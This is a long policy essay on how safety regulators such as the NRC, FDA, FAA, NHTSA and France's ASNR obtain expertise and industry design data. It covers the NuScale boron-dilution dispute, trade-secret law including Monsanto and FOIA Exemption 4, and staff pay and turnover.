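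The hardest problem in the review concerned boron, which NuScale dissolves in the cooling water because it absorbs neutrons and so helps keep the chain reaction stopped. When the water boils, most of the boron stays in the core, while the steam condenses into nearly pure water that collects around the core. If something pushed enough of this water into the core, the chain reaction could restart fast enough to damage the fuel.

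NRC staff asked about boron dilution in May 2018. NuScale replied with an analysis of long-term cooling but had still not dealt properly with the diluted water outside the core. According to the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, the company recorded the omission in February 2020, after the advisory committee had raised the subject. In a letter to the NRC that year, the committee said it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until the problem was solved.

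NuScale then added holes to the riser, the tall column above the core, so that borated water could flow out and mix with the water around it. It calculated that during a slow leak, the water would stay above the holes until the emergency valves opened. NuScale first proposed to assume typical operating conditions and said operators would manage the leak. NRC staff refused and asked for an analysis that allowed for uncertainties and did not rely on operators to act.

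The staff disagreed with parts of that analysis too, so they did their own and found one case in which the water would drop below the holes too early. That case combined a very small pipe break, a pool at 65°F instead of the usual 100°F, and the least favourable valve behaviour. They still accepted the design, because so many things had to go wrong together and because the reactor would stay shut down if every control rod went in, although they would normally have assumed that one rod stuck.

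One NRC scientist, Shanlai Lu, formally disagreed. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, argued that the holes would be useless once the emergency valves opened, because the water level would then fall below them. NuScale had assumed that the borated water above the core mixed completely with the water in the core. Lu assumed that only 95 per cent of the borated water returned to the core, and calculated that the chain reaction could restart after about 20 hours even with every control rod inserted.

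Lu's supervisor answered this partly by citing experiments. Tests at VEERA, a Finnish facility, had shown that boiling mixes boron thoroughly, and measurements from the Oregon model suggested that bubbles would also mix the water in the riser with the water in the core. Lu had objected that VEERA had only about 10 centimetres of water above its fuel, compared with three metres in NuScale's reactor. The supervisor replied that this difference did not matter because the NRC had used the tests only as evidence of mixing.

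Lu also warned that operators trying to restore normal conditions might inject water and push the diluted water into the core. Lu estimated that this could damage the core between once in 3 million and once in 30,000 years of operation. Multiplying the probabilities in Lu's paper gives about once in 300,000 years at worst, so the higher of the two frequencies looks ten times too high, unless the emergency valves open more often than the minimum rate Lu used. The supervisor considered such a mistake very unlikely because it would take several deliberate steps, and left recovery procedures to the companies that would run the plants.

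In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), the advisory committee recommended approval but shared part of Lu's concern. It wrote that the holes would stop working once the emergency valves opened, and that the water around the core could lose too much boron within a few hours. It wanted a recovery plan with a stronger technical basis. Lu had suggested a system to add boron without operators or power, but the supervisor thought it unnecessary and said the NRC should not dictate a particular design change.

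NuScale's next, more powerful design has such a system. Baskets of boron oxide inside the containment vessel dissolve in the returning water, and the riser has more holes. The earlier design had also needed an exemption from an NRC rule, because its chain reaction could restart at up to 2 per cent power if a control rod stuck. With these changes, NuScale no longer asked for the exemption.

According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025), NuScale's calculated margin against a restart was still small, though the company had made several cautious assumptions. NRC staff checked the mixing with their own fluid dynamics calculations and concluded that the reactor would stay shut down. The committee accepted this but asked NuScale to calculate how much extra margin its assumptions provided. Power Magazine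 reported that the NRC issued its final safety evaluation on 28 May 2025 and approved the design after reviewing it for less than two years.

Comparing the two codes alone would probably not have produced these changes. A calculation can reveal mistakes only in the processes it represents, and NuScale dealt with the water outside the core only because the committee asked about it. But without its own models, the NRC would have had to take NuScale's word on whether the holes and baskets were enough.

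### Experts who also work for the industry

Few large test rigs exist for reactor accidents, so a regulator may have to use the same one as the company whose reactor it is reviewing. In the 1990s Westinghouse tested the safety systems of its AP600 reactor on a model at Oregon State University, and the NRC ran its own confirmatory tests there. This was cheaper than building another model, but if the model misrepresented the reactor, both sets of results could be wrong in the same way.

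The NRC reduced that risk by also testing the AP600 at ROSA, a larger facility in Japan. *ROSA/AP600 testing* reports that the NRC paid for the modifications under a research agreement with the Japanese institute that owned the rig. ROSA had about 1/30 of the AP600's volume, compared with 1/200 for the Oregon model and 1/395 for a rig Westinghouse used in Italy. The tests suggested that the safety systems worked as designed and that the core would not overheat in the accidents studied, though researchers identified three phenomena that deserved attention (*NRC confirmatory AP600 safety system phase I testing in the ROSA/AP600 test*). They gave the NRC evidence from a rig that Westinghouse had not used, although the NRC did not need them to certify the design.

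Working for the ministry that promotes nuclear power creates a similar conflict. Ghan and Bessette (1997) assessed for the NRC whether the RELAP5 code was good enough to check the AP600 reactor. Ghan worked at the Idaho laboratory, which had developed RELAP5 and did the study under a contract with the Energy Department. The engineers may have been entirely objective, but they were judging their own laboratory's code for use on a reactor that the department, their main customer, had helped pay to develop.

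The IAEA recommends that an organisation working for both a regulator and a company should not do the same analysis for both, or use the same people, equipment or computer tools for both. An organisation helping to review a new plant must therefore do none of the applicant's licensing work.

The rules about equipment and tools are the hardest to follow. The IAEA accepts that regulators and companies often use the same equipment and tools because there may be no equally reliable alternative, but says that separate teams should at least use them independently. In France, for example, the state atomic energy commission, the utility EDF, the reactor builder and IRSN jointly developed CATHARE, the country's main computer code for loss-of-coolant accidents. Sharing the work gave IRSN a better code than it could easily have built alone, but made it harder to notice an error in the underlying physics.

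American law requires anyone seeking a research or evaluation contract with the NRC to disclose possible conflicts of interest beforehand. The NRC can refuse the contract or add conditions to limit the conflict, but it has separate procedures for work by other federal agencies. These rules can keep engineers from reviewing their own work. They do much less about conflicts that arise from who owns a laboratory, because two separate teams at a national laboratory still work for a department that wants more reactors. That is why it matters that the NRC has its own research budget and enough experts to question what the laboratories send it.

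### The French merger

In France, one public body, IRSN, used to assess the risks, and another, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), decided what to do about them. Early in 2023 the government proposed merging them, but deputies rejected the merger that March, complaining that it was badly prepared. A law of 21 May 2024 then created the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ASNR), which took over ASN's work and nearly all of IRSN's on 1 January 2025, according to ASNR (2026).

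In a committee debate in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, supporters of the merger argued that France's nuclear revival would bring many more safety files, and more complicated ones, for years to come. A single body can set one list of priorities for its experts and avoid passing each file between two organisations. Supporters could also point to the United States and Japan, where the regulator employs its own experts.

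Opponents thought the merger would make the experts less independent. The trade union CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* argues that the body making a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. An expert whose managers want a plant approved might soften a finding before anyone outside the agency sees it. The CGT had an interest in the outcome because it represented staff affected by the merger, but the AEC's suppression of its own experts' findings shows that the danger is real.

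Lu's case suggests that a merged agency can keep disagreements visible. Lu worked for the regulator and lost the argument, but the NRC had a formal procedure for dissent, and both Lu's paper and the supervisor's reply are public. An outside committee was also examining the problem. Experts could lose under the old French system too, because ASN could overrule IRSN, but the separation meant that a second organisation, with its own managers, could object in writing.

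The merger law requires ASNR to keep expert assessment separate from decisions, and the new agency's internal rules have to set out how this works in practice. At a later Assemblée nationale hearing on implementing the law, a speaker listed this separation among five things to watch, along with research, emergency readiness, recruitment, and openness to the public.

In its first year, ASNR set up a single crisis centre and a joint staff body, recruited a scientific director and decided how it would publish expert opinions, according to ASNR (2026). It was still merging two computer systems. In March 2026, it described itself as fully operational and said its own experts gave it technical autonomy (ASNR, 2026).

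This is the agency's own account, and it mostly concerns organisation. Better evidence would be how often ASNR's commissioners decline to follow a published opinion from its experts, compared with how often ASN departed from IRSN's advice. A sharp fall in disagreements would be hard to interpret, since the experts and commissioners might agree more often now that they work together, but it would give parliament a reason to ask the experts about it.

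## Access to company designs and the protection of trade secrets

NRC staff could dispute NuScale's calculations because NuScale had given them its design. Companies hand over this valuable information mainly because they cannot sell their products otherwise. The FDA, the FAA and the NRC can refuse approval to an applicant that withholds data, so the agencies rarely need to go to court to get it.

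Regulators can also inspect companies, a power that matters most once a product is on sale. FDA inspectors may enter a drug factory at any reasonable time, and if the owner refuses or delays them, the law treats the factory's drugs as adulterated. NHTSA relies more heavily on such powers because it does not approve vehicles before they are sold. It can demand records, inspect factories and seek fines. In 2010 Toyota paid a fine of $16.4 million, the maximum at the time, for taking too long to report accelerator pedals that could stick.

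### Files, inspections and resident inspectors

A drug company sends the FDA its files, including trial datasets and a description of how it makes the drug, and the agency keeps them. A reviewer can return to a file years later, or compare it with a rival's, without telling the company what caught their attention. But the agency holds secrets that an employee could leak and that the public can request.

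Aircraft makers send the FAA plans, reports and test results, but they keep much of the underlying design data and open it to inspection. Where the FAA has delegated work to a company's unit, its officials may inspect the related records at any time and for any reason. Leaving the data with the companies saves the agency from storing records on millions of parts and keeps those records largely out of reach of public requests. But inspectors have to know what to ask for, and the FAA's reviewers didn't know what to ask for about MCAS.

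The NRC stations its own employees, called resident inspectors, at nuclear power plants. The programme dates from 1977 and grew after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC has long kept at least two inspectors at each operating site. They live nearby, work only on that plant, watch tests and maintenance, and read the operators' logs. The plant's owner must give them a rent-free office and immediate access, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

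People who work beside the same operators every day may come to trust them too much. The NRC therefore normally moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years and bars them from owning shares in the companies they inspect. The drawback of rotation is that each new inspector has to learn an unfamiliar plant.

Inspectors who are on site can still fail to recognise a danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining. NRC inspectors had known about acid deposits on the lid two years earlier but had not realised how serious they were.

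### Drug master files

Sometimes the company applying for approval does not know the secret the regulator needs to see. A drug company may buy its active ingredient from a supplier that will not reveal its process, perhaps because the drug company could later become a competitor. The supplier can send the details directly to the FDA in a drug master file.

The supplier then gives each customer a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file when it reviews that customer's application. FDA staff read the file only when an application refers to it, and they do not approve or reject the file itself. If they find a fault, they explain it to the supplier and tell the applicant only that a problem exists.

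This lets the FDA check a process without the supplier having to trust its customers with the details, and one file can support many applications. However, the applicant becomes responsible for a drug whose ingredients it may not fully understand. In 2018 companies recalled valsartan, a blood pressure drug, after tests found a probable carcinogen in the active ingredient from a Chinese supplier. A change in the supplier's process years earlier had created the impurity. The FDA said afterwards that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how it could form, so sharing the process with customers might not have helped, although it would have given more chemists a chance to notice the problem.

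### NASA and Toyota's throttle software

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers and safety campaigners suspected the electronics that had replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine's throttle. NHTSA had too little expertise to examine the software without help, so it brought in NASA engineers in April 2010.

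Toyota gave the engineers its proprietary source code in confidence. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of it, examined the circuits and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. Meanwhile NHTSA analysed consumer complaints, warranty data and crash investigations, according to the National Academies.

In February 2011 NHTSA announced that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic fault behind the large unintended accelerations. The only causes the two agencies had identified were sticking pedals and pedals trapped by floor mats. NHTSA said it was considering rules to require event data recorders and brakes that override the accelerator in all passenger vehicles.

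The full report, NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), was more cautious than the announcement. The engineers found that a particular pair of failures in the pedal sensors, or a software malfunction that the monitoring system missed, might open the throttle without the car recording a fault. They did not find that either had caused the reported accelerations, but they warned that nobody could prove such complex software free of errors.

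NHTSA published the findings with Toyota's confidential material blacked out. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it "extremely difficult" for independent experts to work out how the agencies had reached their conclusions. A second critique, written for Safety Research & Strategies that July, argued that NASA had answered too narrow a question. NASA's engineers had concentrated on cases in which the throttle opened wide and the brakes reportedly failed to stop the car, although drivers had complained of several other kinds of acceleration.

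Other outsiders read Toyota's code only because people sued. In 2013 Michael Barr, a software expert hired by the plaintiffs, told an Oklahoma jury that his team had found faults that could leave the throttle open. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed that the main processor's memory could correct its own errors. The jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry, and the company then settled.

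One verdict, based partly on a paid expert's testimony, does not establish that software caused the other accelerations. But if Barr was right about the memory, NASA's engineers were wrong about the hardware despite their access to confidential information. Publishing the redacted material in 2011 might have exposed the mistake sooner, though with some harm to Toyota.

### Leaks and public requests

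Companies would be more reluctant to cooperate if officials could pass their designs to competitors. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Those who do can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. In practice, agencies have little choice, because the Trade Secrets Act usually forbids officials to release the same information.

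To decide whether a company's information was confidential, courts for decades generally asked whether disclosing it would cause "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court dropped that test in a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper requested food stamp figures for individual shops. As the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) explains, the majority held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court did not decide whether such a promise is always necessary.

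Justice Breyer and two colleagues would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business. Breyer objected that a law meant to expose relations between government and business to scrutiny should not stop working "whenever government and business wish it so". The objection has force in safety regulation, where an agency may want to hide its own mistakes. Justice Gorsuch replied for the majority that Congress had sought a balance, and that companies may need assurances of secrecy before giving the government vital information. His argument is stronger for voluntary programmes than for aircraft certification, where a manufacturer must supply the evidence anyway.

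After the 737 MAX crashes, the passenger group FlyersRights tested the exemption by requesting the documents the FAA was using to decide whether the aircraft could fly again. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. In March 2023 the group's president, Paul Hudson, complained in *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief* (2023) that independent experts still could not evaluate the aircraft.

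In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), the D.C. Circuit rejected all four of the group's arguments. The group argued that Boeing could not expect secrecy after the FAA had promised transparency and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The judges considered these promises too general, especially since FAA policy forbids staff to release an applicant's design data without the applicant's written permission.

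FlyersRights also wanted the FAA's comments on Boeing's submissions. The court let the agency withhold or redact them because they would have revealed what Boeing had written. The group argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance amounted to secret law. The judges disagreed, because those methods applied only to the MAX and the FAA did not have to accept them from anyone else. Finally, the group said the FAA could have released more of each document. A Boeing employee had testified that even the tables of contents would give competitors "a roadmap" to the company's methods, and the court accepted that almost nothing useful could be separated from the confidential material.

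Justice Breyer's test might not have changed the result, since Boeing and the FAA both said disclosure would harm the company's competitive position. The larger obstacle is that judges applying Exemption 4 cannot weigh that harm against the public's interest in safety. Outsiders can sometimes see more by other means. The expert panel on Boeing did, but its members had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

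### Whether compulsory submission takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, argued that the EPA was taking its safety data, which had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. Under a 1978 law, the EPA could release much of this data to the public. It could also use the data to assess a competitor's application, but in most cases only after ten years of exclusive use or if the competitor offered to pay for it.

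In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as such. A company can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, as it can with other property. The Court also agreed that disclosure could destroy this property, because a trade secret is valuable only while its owner can keep competitors from using it.

Monsanto also had to show that it had reasonably expected the EPA to keep the data secret. The Court therefore looked at the law in force when the company submitted each set of data.

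| When Monsanto submitted the data | Pesticide law at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule on disclosing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Explicit protection for data designated as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Disclosure of most safety data allowed | No |

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the data submitted before 1972. Officials could already be imprisoned under the Trade Secrets Act for unauthorised disclosure, so she thought companies had at least as much reason to expect secrecy before 1972 as afterwards. The majority answered that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality, and that a company in an industry of such public concern should have foreseen that the government might one day favour disclosure. O'Connor's objection is persuasive, because the industry was no less regulated between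 1972 and 1978, and the majority did protect data submitted in those years.

For data submitted after 1978, the majority also relied on the premise that Monsanto had submitted it voluntarily in exchange for permission to sell. The company knew the conditions and could have kept its secrets by selling only abroad. That is a hard choice for a company whose largest market is the United States, but Monsanto did not dispute that the government could regulate pesticides, and it had kept submitting data since the 1978 law. In 2015 the Court refused to apply the same reasoning to raisin growers, because selling ordinary food is not a special benefit that the government grants. Drugs, airliners and reactors are more like pesticides than ordinary food in this respect.

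The ruling also limits which losses the government may have to compensate. If published data reveal that a product has harmful side effects and sales fall because customers value it less, the government owes the company nothing. The company may have a claim only for the advantage that competitors gain from its data. Even then, the government can usually publish first and pay afterwards. The justices therefore overturned an order that had stopped the EPA from using the 1978 law.

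The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to drug prices in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug companies to explain certain prices and can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it, though it had never done so. The judges rejected the industry's claim that every such publication would be a taking of property, partly because drug companies have long been heavily regulated and should expect disclosure rules.

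The judges left open whether a particular disclosure might be a taking, so PhRMA (2026), the industry's trade association, overstated this ruling when it told the Supreme Court that drug companies could never bring such a claim under it. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If they take it, they may decide how far a history of regulation weakens a company's claim to secrecy, which would matter to aircraft and reactor makers too. The AI company xAI is making a similar claim against a California law on disclosing training data. A judge declined to block the law in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)).

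### Publishing regulators' files

Secrecy has benefits. A competitor who could read how a company makes a drug might copy it without paying for the research, and a company that expected publication might put less in writing. Both concerns apply more to manufacturing methods than to safety test results. The 1978 pesticide law allows disclosure of most health and safety data but generally protects manufacturing processes. Safety information is harder to separate from design information for aircraft, because an analysis of how a system might fail also describes how it works.

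Europe has gone further than the United States in publishing drug companies' evidence. In October 2016 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, including reports from applications that companies withdraw or regulators refuse. It suspended most of this work in December 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in September 2023.

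Companies can ask the EMA to remove commercially confidential information from trial reports before it publishes them. In the first year the EMA published about 1.3 million pages and removed such information from about 0.01 per cent of them. This suggests that trial reports contain few real trade secrets, although the EMA decided what qualified and companies had wanted it to remove more. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected the argument that such reports are confidential by default. A company has to explain how releasing a particular passage would harm it, which is closer to Justice Breyer's position than to that of the US Supreme Court majority.

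Outside researchers had already used these reports to assess a drug's benefits. After a long campaign, a team from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, obtained the full trial reports on the flu drug Tamiflu, which governments had stockpiled. In 2014 the team concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The next year another group, funded by a grant from the drug's maker, analysed patient records and found fewer hospital admissions among infected patients who took the drug. Access to the evidence allowed researchers outside the company and the regulators to debate the drug's benefits, although it did not resolve the disagreement.

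The FDA publishes its reviews of drugs it approves, but for decades it generally kept its rejections secret, so investors and patients learned of them mainly from the companies. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' announcements and found that the announcements left out about 85 per cent of the agency's concerns. When the FDA had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, companies did not mention the request about 40 per cent of the time.

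In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 rejection letters for drugs it later approved. Many of the letters were already public in its approval files. The FDA took a more important step that September, when it released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal information before publishing the letters.

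Publishing these letters can help other companies avoid a trial design that has already failed, and spare patients from joining a similar trial. It also lets outsiders see whether the agency treats companies consistently. But a small company may find it harder to raise money after its letter is published, even if the fault is fixable, such as a problem at a supplier's factory.

Companies might also argue that the FDA had promised them secrecy, because its regulations generally barred it from revealing even that an unapproved application existed, unless that was already public. Under *Monsanto*, this argument is stronger for applications submitted before September 2025, since later applicants had some warning. But a company would still have to show that the letter revealed something competitors could use. It would not be enough that its share price fell because investors learned the trial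 had failed.

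## Recruiting and keeping engineers against industry pay

A regulator can use a company's design files only if its own staff can understand them. The people who can do this are mostly engineers, doctors and statisticians whom the regulated companies also want to hire, usually for more money.

### The pay gap

The US government pays most of its professional staff on the General Schedule, a national scale of 15 grades. In January 2021 the top grade paid $144,128 to $172,500 in Washington, D.C., according to *FDA Workforce* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. By 2025 the maximum had risen to $195,200.

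In 2018 the FDA reported that salaries in ten of its most important occupations were at least 20 per cent below the private-sector average. It had particular trouble filling supervisory posts because it could not pay enough to make the extra responsibility attractive.

The gap remains even where Congress has let the FDA pay more. Using 2019 data, the agency found that a supervising regulatory lawyer in the middle of one of its special pay bands earned 10 per cent less than the market median. In 2021 the middle of that band was $199,758. If the gap was still 10 per cent, the market median would have been about $222,000, and a lawyer at the top of the General Schedule would have earned about 22 per cent less than that median. The FDA found that the gap widened in the higher bands, so the agency probably has the most trouble competing for its most senior experts.

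### Ways round the General Schedule

Congress has freed some safety agencies from parts of this system. In 1995 it exempted the FAA from most civil-service law, and the following year the agency began running its own personnel system. The FAA sets its own pay bands, but no employee's basic salary may exceed the Administrator's.

The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC hire people outside the civil-service laws when it considers this necessary, but the NRC generally can't pay them more than the ordinary civil-service scale allows for an equally demanding job. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 loosened this pay limit for a limited number of exceptionally qualified specialists.

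The FDA's special hiring authority comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and covers only scientific, technical and professional staff who work on medical products. Under the ordinary rules, the FDA must advertise a job publicly, rank the applicants and give preference to veterans. Under the Cures Act, it can write its own job description, approach a candidate directly and appoint that person after documenting that they are "outstanding and qualified". In 2021, it could pay non-executive staff up to $235,553 under the Act, and its most senior executives up to $400,000.

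Letting agencies write their own job descriptions may matter nearly as much as pay. The government's standard for pharmacologists requires a set number of chemistry credits, so it can exclude someone with a relevant doctorate who took too few chemistry courses as an undergraduate. Officials at the government's central personnel office told GAO that updating the standard for one occupation often takes six months to a year.

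NHTSA has neither its own personnel system nor an equivalent of the Cures Act. The central personnel office can let an agency hire without ranking applicants when candidates are in severely short supply, but this speeds up hiring without raising pay. NHTSA competes for software specialists with carmakers and driverless-car companies, which can also offer shares. In 2010, NHTSA lacked the expertise to examine Toyota's throttle software without NASA's help.

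### Whether higher pay closed the gaps

In 2007, before the Cures Act, an internal FDA working group found that turnover in key scientific areas was twice that of other government agencies. It concluded that the FDA could not fulfil its mission with the scientific staff it had.

The Act's effect is harder to measure. By October 2021 the FDA had 1,150 employees on Cures Act pay, about 6 per cent of its workforce. An earlier analysis found that most people on this pay already worked for the agency, so at first the authority did more to keep staff than to recruit them. FDA officials pointed out that retention had improved since 2018 but acknowledged that the pandemic's economic uncertainty and generous remote-work rules might also have contributed. The FDA had no measure that could separate these causes.

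The FDA's biologics centre limited its use of the authority to pay more because it had a small budget and would have to keep paying the higher salaries for years. The centres' different policies also led to unequal pay and a perception that they were poaching one another's staff, according to Government Executive (2022). *GAO finds HHS not using new authority for hiring top scientists* (Mezher, 2020) reported that the health department did not use another of the Act's provisions, an expanded service for senior scientists, at all in its first few years.

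The most thorough recent audit is Eastern Research Group's *PDUFA VII/BsUFA III Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025), which the FDA commissioned under its user-fee agreements. It found that attrition in the drug centre fell from an average of 6 per cent in 2018–20 to 4.6 per cent by late 2024, and in the biologics centre from 8 to 5.4 per cent. These rates were lower than the drug industry's, even though the industry paid more.

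Pay therefore can't be the main reason people stay. Staff told Eastern Research Group that they valued the FDA's public health mission, and most said that flexible schedules and full-time remote work influenced their decision to stay. But scientists who care most about money probably never apply, so the FDA could keep nearly everyone it hires and still lack people with a skill that industry pays very well for.

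The agency also loses good candidates because hiring is slow. Staff said filling a post usually took 5 to 18 months, and some applicants heard nothing for so long that they assumed the FDA had rejected them. The Cures Act helped. The FDA's central hiring office took an average of 47 business days to process appointments under the Act in 2021, but only 26 or 27 in 2024 for staff below executive level. These figures cover only part of the hiring process, and the FDA could not supply figures for the whole.

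People at the FAA disagreed about whether it had a staff shortage. Managers gave a lack of resources as one reason for delegating more certification work to manufacturers. Three unions representing the certification staff, PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, replied in their *Aircraft Certification “Transformation” Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017) that staffing had risen continually while the workload had been stable for a decade. The unions had their members' jobs to protect, but their argument had merit. An agency needs fewer engineers if it does less of the work itself, as the FAA was planning to.

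### Moves between regulator and industry

The usual objection to letting regulators' staff move to industry is that they may be lenient with companies that might later hire them. Even an honest reviewer who hopes for an industry job may try to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

In a 2016 research letter in *The BMJ*, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad used LinkedIn, publication records and other public sources to track 55 FDA reviewers who had worked on approved cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 26 of the reviewers had left the agency and that 15 of those (58 per cent of those who left and 27 per cent of the whole group) later worked or consulted for drug companies.

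It is not surprising that 47 per cent of these reviewers had left, because a group that loses 6 per cent of its members each year will have lost about 46 per cent after ten years (1 − 0.94^10). The number who went to the industry they had regulated is more striking. The true number may be higher, because Bien and Prasad could not trace every reviewer's later job, according to The Hospitalist.

The count doesn't show that any reviewer made a lenient decision, and Bien and Prasad found no impropriety. In a Q&A in *The Scientist*, Prasad, who later ran the FDA's biologics centre, suggested only that the prospect of an industry job might make a reviewer "more likely to want to be agreeable". To test this, researchers would have to compare how reviewers who later joined industry and those who stayed judged similar applications. Bien and Prasad could not make that comparison, because rejections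 were then secret and they could identify only reviewers named on approvals. The rejection letters released since 2025 might make such a study easier, although a letter might not name everyone who worked on the review.

Cancer medicine may also be unusual. Kaestner and Prasad (2017), in *The availability of jobs in the biopharmaceutical industry*, found 45 times as many industry jobs in blood and cancer medicine as in other medical specialties, so a reviewer of arthritis drugs may get far fewer industry offers.

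Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, told KFF Health News that so many people check each important decision that an individual could hardly act inappropriately without someone noticing. This is a good answer to the worry about one biased reviewer, but it is less convincing if many of the people checking hope for the same jobs. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the British body that assesses whether medicines are worth their cost, similarly points out that a move to industry does not show that a particular official favoured companies. It adds that theories of regulatory capture predict that an agency with many such moves is more likely to serve the industry.

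*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues that close relationships between FDA staff and industry have sometimes helped a drug win approval on little evidence, citing the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. But it says regulatory capture doesn't fully explain how the agency and companies deal with each other.

Supporters of movement between regulators and industry say it spreads knowledge in both directions. Sharfstein argued that former FDA staff help companies complete the right research before they apply, which saves everyone time. An engineer who comes from industry may know where a design team tends to cut corners. The prospect of a well-paid job later can also attract able people to government work despite the modest salary. It may reward rigour too, since a company preparing for a hard review has reason to hire someone who knows how to conduct one. These arguments are plausible,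 but the evidence for them is mostly the testimony of people who have worked in the system.

Banning former staff from all industry work would probably do more harm than good, because it would make recruitment harder. Narrower rules deal with the clearest conflicts of interest. The FDA requires senior officials to wait before working for industry, and forbids former staff from revealing companies' secrets. The 2020 law on aircraft certification also restricts the later employment of some FAA staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

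### Staff losses in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the health department announced about 10,000 job cuts, including about 3,500 at the FDA, as Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*, reported. Others took early retirement or accepted offers to resign. FDA's *Net Hiring Data* gives these figures for the 2025 fiscal year:

| FDA centre | Staff at start | Joined | Left | Staff at end |
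|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6,044 | 126 | 1,219 | 4,951 |
| Biologics | 1,373 | 101 | 325 | 1,149 |

The drug centre shrank by 18 per cent and the biologics centre by 16 per cent. Four times as many people left the drug centre as in the previous year. By the end of December 2025 the two centres had lost another 90 people between them. In early 2026 the drug centre hired more people, but more still left than joined, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*.

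These figures probably overstate the loss of reviewers. Melanie Keller, the FDA's deputy chief operating officer, said at the agency's *Hiring and Retention Assessment Public Meeting* (2025) that the layoffs fell mainly on administrative and business staff. Those laid off included many of the people who helped the two centres to hire, and the agency's central personnel offices shrank by about 30 per cent, so the FDA had fewer recruiters when it had to start rebuilding.

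In January 2025 the government also ordered staff back to the office full time, ending remote work, which had been one of the main reasons people gave for staying. Eastern Research Group predicted that attrition would rise substantially that year. The Cures Act pay bands were still in place, but they could not prevent layoffs.

The effect on reviews looks small so far, though the evidence is mixed. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal year 2024. For those received in fiscal year 2025, it could meet at most eight, according to preliminary figures in its *Performance Report to Congress*. But it had acted on time on every new drug or biologic application that had come due.

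The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, a consultancy's summary of an Endpoints News analysis, also reports that the agency met nearly all its deadlines for the 53 new drugs it approved in 2025. That finding excludes drugs the FDA rejected or had not yet decided on. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*, the investment bank RBC Capital Markets found that the FDA missed 11 per cent of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4 per cent. A quarter contains few decisions, so a handful of late ones could account for much of the rise.

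Deadlines also measure only speed. An overworked reviewer can finish on time by testing fewer assumptions or asking the company fewer questions, and any resulting safety problems might take years to appear. Bilodeau reported that by November 2026 drug developers were finding the agency harder to deal with.

NHTSA lost about a quarter of its staff between the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, a larger share than either FDA centre lost. It has fewer ways to replace those employees because it must usually offer General Schedule salaries.

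### Borrowing, contracting and training

An agency that can't hire an expert can sometimes borrow one, as NHTSA did with NASA's engineers, or pay a laboratory for the work, as the NRC does. Both options suit problems too rare to keep a specialist busy all year. But an agency without experts of its own will struggle to ask the right question and judge the answer.

Borrowed experts can have conflicts of interest too. Drug companies later paid 66 of 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on approvals, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. These payments don't prove the advice was biased, but most of them would not be covered by rules on later employment for FDA staff.

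Training creates expertise that stays with the agency, but it is slow. In 2012 the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group, found that new scientific and technical staff at the FDA took one to three years to learn the job. Including hiring time, the agency may take about one and a half to four and a half years to replace an experienced reviewer.

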